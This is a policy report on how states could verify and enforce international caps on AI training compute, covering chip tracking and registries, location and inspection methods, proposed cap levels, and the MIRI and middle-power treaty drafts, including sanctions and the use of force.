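Fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, so a monitor could enter each chip's serial number in a registry when the chip leaves the factory. Every company that handled the chip would record the transfer until it reached a declared data centre. This requires access to factories and sales records but doesn't expose AI models or code. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry within a year.

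Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to be good enough for now. As a last resort, governments could stop production at the few plants that matter. Tracking works equally well for a high cap and a low one because it follows each chip individually. It would be weakest against new factories, since a small secret plant might eventually be enough if dangerous AI needed less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

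Those problems begin when the chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) studies how the United States could enforce its export controls. Customers buy from Nvidia, server makers, or a large and scattered network of resellers. Following every sale would be impractical, and sellers can forge documents.

Inspectors who visit a data centre can check serial numbers themselves, but they can also be fooled. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet and test whether the equipment runs.

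They also suggest a cheaper check. An inspectorate could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. A chip that is in another country will probably arrive late or not at all. If 5,000 of a country's million registered chips were missing, about 600 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 were missing from a stock of only 50,000, about 30 requests would be enough. These simple probability estimates assume that the owner cannot substitute a fake.

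Chips can also help verify their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because many things can delay a signal on a network. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run.

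This check starts only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it misses diversions during shipping. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a powerful state with physical access to them. In 2024 they expected location checks to take two to four years of work.

The United States may soon require something like this for exports. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia has also announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software,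 which can track processors for US government audits.

In March, Nvidia's industry association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The trackers would show where a chip was but could not switch it off.

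Nvidia's announcement is good evidence that tracking is practical, but the system would not yet let two rivals check each other, because an American company runs the software for American auditors. China would want equal visibility into data centres in the United States and some control over the timing servers. Chinese-made chips would also need a tracking system that American officials trust.

### Showing what known chips are doing

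If inspectors know where a chip is, they can read the code it runs. This requires no new technology, but they would see some of the most valuable secrets a government or company has. At the other extreme, the owner can cut the power, which proves that the chips are not training anything but also stops all useful work. Scher and Thiergart describe several methods in between. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of how soon each could be ready.

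| Method | What monitors observe | Access they need | Feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | Physical access and cameras, but no code | High, under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns | Sensor readings, compared with earlier ones from approved work | Temporary access to code | High, under 2 years |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the results match the owner's records | Code, data and models, inside a facility both sides trust | Medium, 1–5 years |
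| Sealed monitoring device beside each chip | The chip's operations or messages | Installation in every server | Medium, 2–5 years |

Slowing the links works because training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange far more data than answering users in text does. During training, each group processes different examples and repeatedly sends the others its corrections to the model, known as gradients. A monitor could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

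This is probably the most useful method if governments want an agreement soon, but it could interfere with AI services that handle images or video. It also may not last, because developers are learning to train with slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using ordinary internet links between continents. Those models are small, but a state could accept some extra cost to train a larger one in secret.

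Software has used measurements of power and network use to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to the same survey. But those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically measured how accurate the software is when an operator tries to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford such a disguise, so they would let inspectors see the code briefly, record the readings that approved work produces, and come back if the readings changed.

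Repeating part of a training run gives much stronger evidence. The owner keeps copies of the model from different stages, along with the data and settings. The monitor chooses a few short segments, runs them again and checks that the results match. This takes far less computing than the original run. The facility can be limited to reporting whether the records were correct, but both governments would have to trust that its hardware had no hidden way to leak what it processed, and building that trust could take years.

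*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that nobody has to monitor every chip or server. The recordings could help a monitor check the owner's claims, but they would reveal nothing about chips the owner had not declared.

Sealed devices could do more, such as counting a chip's operations and controlling which other chips it communicates with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such devices as ideas without working prototypes. It rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones an international treaty would need most were among the least developed.

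A data centre can show that it has stayed under a compute cap without explaining every second of computing, as long as the unexplained time is too short for a violation. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, an H100 would need about 694,000 hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a run of that size within the month. To rule out a slower run spread over a year, it would have to account for more than 99% of that year's chip-hours.

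Even when an owner keeps honest records, a run can use more computation than declared, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that used 1.5 times as much. The undeclared portion is five times the size of a run allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner might be telling the truth about the extra work, but the monitor would need a way to check.

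Baker and colleagues conclude that methods based on chips and attached devices could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance. But until engineers make substantial progress on these methods, a determined state will probably be able to get around them.

### Comparing the proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which set a cap. The others deal mainly with how to verify one. The table gives the four sets of numbers, with limits on computing speed converted to H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

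| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | 10²² FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP or about 1,000 H100s |

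The highest training cap is a thousand times the lowest. The MIRI draft separately limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals have the same training cap but very different limits on cluster size. The largest cluster Miotti would allow would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while Aguirre's would take less than ten months.

The next table gives estimates of how long different numbers of H100s would need to reach each cap, assuming that every chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and that the connections between chips are fast enough. Newer chips would need less time, and widely scattered chips would probably need more.

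| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The MIRI draft's monitoring threshold makes sense given these numbers. An owner with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to exceed the training cap, and someone would probably notice or change the rules before then. But a state with 5,000 chips outside the agreement could exceed the cap in about six days, and satellites might never find the chips.

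A cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the largest undisguised cluster that satellites are likely to miss, would take eight years to reach it. If a state somehow hid all the roughly one million chips that may be unaccounted for, it could reach the cap in 29 days, but linking the chips together in secret would be an enormous project. But the high cap allows far more powerful AI. Negotiators who want a low cap because they fear AI more would need much more intrusive inspections.

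### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap, and Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. The true rate is uncertain because developers keep many methods secret and AI systems that help with research could speed up progress. The table therefore also includes sixfold and sixteenfold gains to illustrate faster progress.

| Efficiency gain per year | Value of the same FLOP after two years | Cap that would then match 10²⁴ FLOP today | Time 16 H100s would need |
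|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 16 times | 256 times as much | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

At the fastest rate, 16 chips could do in a week what would have taken them five years when the parties signed. The parties could lower the cap each year, but the monitors would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. In this example, the cap needed to preserve the original limit on capability would fall below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP within two years.

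Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as caps fall, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two tasks do. A monitor can watch a known chip no matter how low the cap is. But far more buildings could hold 100 chips than 10,000, and a building with 100 chips hardly looks different from its neighbours.

A training cap also misses inference, the computing used to run a finished model. Many recent models work through a problem at length, or try several solutions, before they answer, so giving them more computing can improve the result without new training. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP of inference every 29 days without breaking a training cap of that size. Slow links between groups of chips would not prevent this either, because monitors would keep the links fast enough for inference.

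Developers can also pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or train an existing model further. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training covers part of this. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict inference as well as training.

### Advance warning instead of a cap

Two rivals might accept some monitoring even if neither would accept a cap. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a stricter form of notification between the United States and China, under which a training run above an agreed size would be illegal unless the developer declared it in advance and the other side could monitor it.

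National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the office could ask for a controlled visit. The governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and how they would respond.

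Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, leaves open whether the two governments would want this, but he thinks it is most plausible if both expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead will become permanent. They might then prefer being warned to having to react to a surprise. But if the government in the lead expected a lasting monopoly, it would have little reason to warn anyone.

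Daley sees three problems from the history of arms control that can arise even when states have a shared interest. The first is the transparency–security trade-off. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work.

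His second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and chip purchases to work out when the next model was coming. A government would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from records it handed over years earlier.

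The third warning is that nobody can determine scientifically how much certainty is enough. Daley takes this from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban talks, opponents of a ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The effect was real, but the two camps disagreed about how practical it would be to use, and they made different political judgements about the same risk.

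The estimates of hidden AI clusters could easily cause a similar argument, because Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports claims on both sides. Opponents of an agreement could say that nobody can rule out a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Supporters could reply that such a site would be very hard to conceal and that satellites can already find most sites a tenth of that size.

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives monitors less data, so they are less sure it is complying. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds this up because it helps monitors both find violations and extract secrets.

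Talks could plausibly fail this way, but Daley does not show that they must. The second round of INF talks produced a treaty when the United States asked for less access. Some methods of verifying AI agreements would also reveal fairly little, such as timing a chip's replies to a server. The cycle is most dangerous if the rules require monitors to know what a chip is computing.

Daley wants monitoring systems that can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and that let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could do this against a hostile state. He also recommends joint tests before governments fix their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, but the equivalent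 for AI would have to produce useful results much faster.

The length of a training run also affects whether it is worth declaring. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months, so the other government would have time to react. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips could be over in three days, and the developer may already have copied the model by the time monitors discover the run. An agreement on advance warning therefore works best for the largest runs, which are also the hardest to hide.

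A warning agreement is easier to maintain than a cap meant to keep AI below a fixed level of ability. The parties to a warning agreement would aim to avoid surprises at the frontier, so they could raise the threshold as the largest runs grew, whereas a cap would have to be lowered.

### When only some states take part

Daley's example has two parties, but he notes that a real agreement would also depend on the other countries that host chips and cloud services. Half a percent of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers rent abroad could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about six days.

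Cloud companies could detect much of this from their existing billing records, which show who rented which chips and for how long. A monitor could read these records without seeing the customer's code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that each company sees only its own customers. A customer can divide the work among several providers, so members would need to combine their companies' records.

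In November 2026, the US Commerce Department took a first step towards limiting compute rentals, with a rule to stop Chinese companies from accessing clusters that could train advanced AI. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another measure headed for the defence bill, would go further. Enforcing these rules will presumably require cloud companies to check their customers more carefully, and an agreement could later use the same checks.

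Koopmanschap and Barten's hope that monitors would need to search only once depends on controlling all new production. If a country that makes AI chips stays outside the agreement, the members have to keep looking for smuggled chips and can never be sure that their count is complete. They also have no right to inspect that country's data centres, so they have to rely on satellites and spies to monitor them.

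A high cap would make small holdouts less important at first. A holdout with 5,000 H100s would need about 16 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But if training efficiency tripled every year, then after two years the holdout could train an equally capable model in less than two years. If efficiency rose sixteenfold every year, it would need only about 23 days. The members could respond by raising their own cap or putting pressure on the holdout, but only if they noticed the change in time.

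The members cannot fully control how fast these gains come. If they restricted AI research, some of it could move to countries outside the agreement. Researchers there might publish a more efficient training method, which a cheat inside the agreement could use. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the most important skills. That would be easier in a secret weapons programme than in an industry whose employees regularly change jobs and countries.

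## Treaty drafts that begin with some of the states

The main drafts of a treaty to limit AI differ on which states should join first. One begins with the United States and China and relies on them to bring in everyone else. Another begins with middle powers, which would pressure both superpowers until they joined. Both drafts aim for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, so they would be partial agreements only at first.

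### Washington and Beijing first

In the draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The council acts by consensus. Either country can also veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and organises inspections. In an emergency the head of that body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

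The draft sets two thresholds for training. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this ceiling. The draft would let people keep using those models but not train them much further.

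A separate rule requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. Companies keep ownership of their chips, but those with small clusters may have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training thresholds. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists.

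An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training thresholds but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, member states would elect the other ten, and most decisions would need only a majority. If the agency neither responded to a proposed training run within 30 days nor asked for more time, the developer could go ahead.

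The later draft probably suits the superpowers better, but it is worse for other countries. A Brazilian laboratory planning a medium-sized run would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, and Brazil would have no vote on the rules. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, whereas the earlier draft kept the details of a declared run confidential unless the agency found a violation.

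The council must also reach consensus to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours at a member's request. As written, this would let either founder, the United States or China, block an inspection of its own sites. The two governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members promise asylum.

### How much of the rivalry would have to end?

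The MIRI draft leaves Taiwan's status unresolved. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taipei could declare itself bound without signing, as it has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States.

Under the draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, so most American restrictions on selling chips to China would presumably end. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so Washington could block them. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them. China could buy the chips it wants but might have to stop trying to catch up in manufacturing, and Beijing could see that as a permanent form of the export controls it now resents.

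MIRI thinks rivals can cooperate without first becoming friends. Its paper *The Coalition* lists enemies who joined forces against a more serious threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. These examples show that a common enemy can make cooperation possible without a settlement. But those partners were fighting a third party, and they did not have to open their weapons programmes to each other. Under the MIRI draft, each superpower would have to accept that its own best laboratories were part of the threat.

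The draft therefore doesn't require a settlement over territory and alliances, but it does require very deep cooperation on AI. Its inspectors could stop a rival's research before it began, a power that even close allies rarely give each other. By comparison, inspectors under the INF Treaty monitored what left a missile plant.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. An appendix describes one possible path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

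| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and publish some of the figures. |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips. Other countries join shared research and make safety commitments. |
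| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. |
| 5 | Researchers and governments use the extra time to work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment. |
| 6 | Governments allow superintelligence once they have solutions to those problems. |

The first two stages are partial agreements that could be useful even if no later stage followed. They require some openness but no limit on computing. The difficult step is from the third stage to the fourth, when the two governments go from exchanging information about large training runs to forbidding them.

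A slow start also carries a risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some outside the monitoring system. Tracking chips from the first stage would make this harder. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, adds that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. A government could therefore support the early stages before it has decided that it wants a ban.

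An even smaller first step would be to limit secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Governments that had not yet built any such data centres would give up little, and a later search for hidden chips would be easier.

### What holdouts could do

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has published its own list of ways that countries outside the agreement could undermine it. Besides creating monitoring costs, hosting secret research, taking business from more careful companies and finding more efficient algorithms, holdouts could:

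- build superintelligence themselves, which would make the members' restraint pointless;
- recruit researchers from member countries, where even a few departures could matter because so few people have the necessary skills;
- develop a model more capable than any inside the coalition, so that merely running it would be more dangerous than running the models that members have;
- make a dash for superintelligence that members are not sure they can stop, in which case members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race.

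A dash is the most serious danger to a partial agreement. A holdout could break the agreement without succeeding. If China thought that a third country might succeed and that the United States was about to resume training in response, China would have a reason to resume first.

The coalition would first offer countries rewards for joining. New members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help and have some of their costs paid by richer ones. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell those countries other fairly advanced chips. The draft's definition of an advanced chip covers those made with manufacturing technology from around 2011, which companies still use for cars and household products, so countries that stayed out could have trouble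 getting chips for those products too.

Holdouts could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work. The coalition could later forbid these rentals too. Members would block AI services from outside the coalition and make it a crime for their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research abroad.

The MIRI team expects a holdout's stock to shrink as chips wear out. A country that started with 5,000 H100s and lost a fifth of its remaining chips every year would have 2,560 after three years. But if training efficiency tripled each year, those chips could do what about 69,000 would have done at the start. Refusing to sell chips would therefore not be enough, and the coalition would also have to slow research in the countries where it has the least control.

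### From sanctions to force

If export controls failed, members could impose economic sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. The next step would be what the MIRI draft calls Protective Actions, in which a member could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or bomb a data centre.

Scher and colleagues intend these attacks as a last resort. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its target and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. However, a single member can decide to attack, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. Since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

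There may be too little time for the gentler measures to work. A member that suspects a violation can ask the other government to explain, and that government has five days to do so. With 5,000 H100s, a developer could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect. Members that wanted to stop the run itself would have to move almost immediately from asking questions to sabotage.

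Barnett explains that stopping a dangerous model once it exists would be much harder than preventing its training. Training it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but its owner could then run it on a few. Even an owner who deleted the model could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

The draft also treats all unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An unauthorised training run just over 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would count as such an attempt. It would probably not justify an airstrike under the rule on proportionate force, but a government looking for a pretext could use it.

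### Why leaving would be so hard

A member can withdraw from the MIRI agreement if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. After it leaves, other members may still attack facilities that they have good reason to think are working towards superintelligence.

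Joining would therefore be almost irreversible for a small country. It is harder to believe that the founders would follow the same withdrawal terms. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, and a president who was leaving because he thought the country was in danger would be unlikely to dismantle that compute first. A member of the MIRI team has publicly expressed little confidence in the exact terms and expects governments to negotiate over them at length.

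Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. The two powers could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them. These measures would make a breakout harder but would give governments new things to fight over. In a crisis over Taiwan, each side might worry that the other would shut down computers that its own economy or armed forces needed.

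### Starting without a superpower

NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the superpowers have chosen to pursue their own interests, so middle powers must now build international frameworks for AI safety. Another draft treaty turns that idea into a plan for coercion. Its drafters think most middle powers cannot win an AI race or persuade the superpowers to stop, which would leave them only the option of supporting one superpower and hoping it respects their independence after it wins. The drafters call this the "Vassal's Wager".

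Under the middle-power draft, members could adopt the MIRI draft's rules on training, hardware and research, or similar ones, so the draft does not need its own system for checking chips. It adds a way to make other countries accept those rules.

The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A smaller coalition would anger the superpowers without being able to hurt them much. Waiting also lets governments show one another that they are willing to act before they have to bear the burdens of doing so. The drafters think the threshold is low enough to reach without a superpower. Tlatelolco's waiver, by contrast, let willing states begin immediately, but those states did not have to impose sanctions on anyone.

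The following illustrative examples use rounded 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates. None of these countries has agreed to join.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The group above, with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines | 36% | 21% | Yes |
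| India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 7% | 27% | No |

The easiest route is through the European Union and India. Without India, the rich democracies would need several large developing countries to join, and those countries' governments may have more urgent concerns than superintelligence.

These totals do not measure influence over AI. The European Union and India would have ASML's lithography machines, but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory companies. They could make new factories harder to build, but existing ones would continue to supply the United States for some time. The group with Japan and South Korea would have more control over the supply chain, but its population is too small for it to start.

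### How the coalition would apply pressure

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. At first this might hurt the members most, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the strongest AI systems. A European bank that depended on one of these systems would have to switch to a weaker one.

If an outsider continued with more dangerous research, the members would tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty. All members would respond together, so the target would know what to expect and could not blame a single country. A separate proposal for European governments recommends keeping such thresholds ambiguous, which would let a government avoid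 an unwanted confrontation but make a united response harder.

In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The United Nations Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed whether the right covers an attack that has not yet happened. Extending it to computer research would go much further. Members could agree to this interpretation among themselves, but they could not oblige the United States or China to accept it.

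The drafters justify these measures by arguing that AI differs from nuclear weapons, with which two powers can deter each other indefinitely. In their view, if one country automated all of AI research, its lead would keep growing until nobody could resist it. The case for complete economic isolation depends heavily on this assumption. If competitors could copy a breakthrough within months, a superpower would gain less by racing, and middle powers would have less reason to accept such large costs.

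The plan uses the superpowers' rivalry to bring them in. As the coalition grew, staying out would become more expensive. If China then joined, the United States would face sanctions from China as well as from the middle powers, and would have a strong reason to join too. Each superpower could see this danger, so neither would want to be the last one outside.

This is a clever answer to the claim that the rivalry must be settled first, because the superpowers' hostility would push them towards the agreement. But it works only if each thinks the other might join and obey the rules. Beijing could also sign to turn the sanctions against Washington while continuing its own research in secret. The two governments would eventually need to inspect each other, which is the problem the MIRI draft starts with.

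The drafters accept that their plan depends on timing. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was a few years away, they might put up with enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. The drafters think harsh sanctions could still slow a programme and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence, but they don't estimate how much time.

### Pressing members one at a time

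The most practical objection is that the coalition has to act together, while the United States and China could each put pressure on individual members without coordinating. Washington could threaten one member with tariffs, stop sharing intelligence with it, or refuse it chips. Beijing could close its market to another. Each country would then have to decide whether the agreement was worth more than its relationship with a superpower.

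Suppose the agreement is worth 3 units to each of 20 members, and an angry superpower can do 20 units of damage. If it spreads the damage evenly, each member still gains 2 overall and stays. If it threatens to direct all the damage at one member, that country would lose 17 overall by staying and will probably leave. The superpower can then threaten the next member, and may never have to carry out its threat.

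Acting in unison does not solve this problem, because the target of the sanctions chooses how to retaliate. The other 19 members could each pay the victim 1, leaving everyone with the same small loss. A treaty could set up a fund for these payments, although governments might argue about how much damage a threat had caused.

The drafters conceded that the objection was good and that their first version had not addressed it. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 17, so the coalition would have to threaten its own members with almost as much harm as the superpower did. The drafters put more trust in conviction, since a leader who expects even a successful American superintelligence to end their country's independence would be hard to bribe. That may be true of one leader, but a coalition of democracies would also have to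 survive elections in every member state.

Superpowers can also offer rewards. The United States relaxed its AI chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in a conflict with Iran, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A middle power that wants chips may prefer such an offer to joining an embargo.

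Many of the likely members also depend on the United States for their defence. South Korea, Japan and several members of the European Union host American troops. The middle-power draft can start without a settlement between the United States and China, but its members would need to trust one another enough to risk their most important alliances, and no such coalition exists today.

### Helping the United States instead

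In an essay, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, although they are not certain to beat China. By default, the United States would then dominate the world economy and its allies would have little influence. Forethought therefore advises these allies to help the United States and demand something in return.

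They should mainly demand access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with similar access for their armed forces. They could host data centres, buy a lot of American AI and invest in the companies that develop it, so that refusing them would hurt American interests. As a fallback, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington cut them off.

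Later, the allies could ask for switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches for enforcing a halt, whereas Forethought would use them to guarantee access. If the allies were still falling behind, Forethought would have them demand a pause or, failing that, a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their independence. Forethought admits that such a system might require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and that outsiders would find the system very hard to verify.

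The plan requires much less of allied governments at the start than an embargo would. But it depends on those governments being able to turn to China, and Washington has ways to prevent that. For instance, ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. An ally that relied on American soldiers might also lose more than it gained by threatening to change sides.

Forethought's advice would make the middle-power draft harder to carry out later, because a country that used more American AI would lose more by restricting imports. The two plans also need different relations between the superpowers. Allies can bargain with Washington only while it fears losing them to Beijing, so a US–China settlement would weaken their position. Forethought's plan therefore needs no settlement, but it could help limit computing only if the allies used their influence to obtain a limit.

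### Inspecting mainly one side

Inspections could also be mostly one-sided. Scher and Thiergart's study of verification includes a case in which China mainly inspects the United States. This might be useful if the United States were so far ahead that China feared a sudden and permanent defeat, though it sounds unfair to the Americans.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, discusses whether China would recognise such a lead in time to respond. Progress might be gradual enough for Chinese intelligence to notice, but China might see what American laboratories were doing and still fail to predict the consequences. Regular inspections would give China better information and could make it less tempted to sabotage a data centre because of a rumour.

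One-sided inspection would expose some of the United States' most valuable technology, but it would reduce fear in Beijing and perhaps the risk of an attack. Washington would also need confidence that China was not catching up in the meantime. Epoch AI's middle estimate of China's smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents. If Beijing could gather them all and connect them efficiently, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. One-sided inspection would therefore suit Washington only while US intelligence could monitor China well enough.

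The arrangement would require an American government to accept foreign inspectors without getting equal access in return, which would be very hard to defend in Congress. It would not require agreement on Taiwan or a cap on both countries.

### Could enforcement start a war?

MIRI's *Summary* presents its proposed agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, because governments that can inspect one another and settle disputes have less reason to attack. The summary also accepts narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a state that hadn't joined would have made no such promise.

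Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that they can keep the fighting limited. Iran responded in 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

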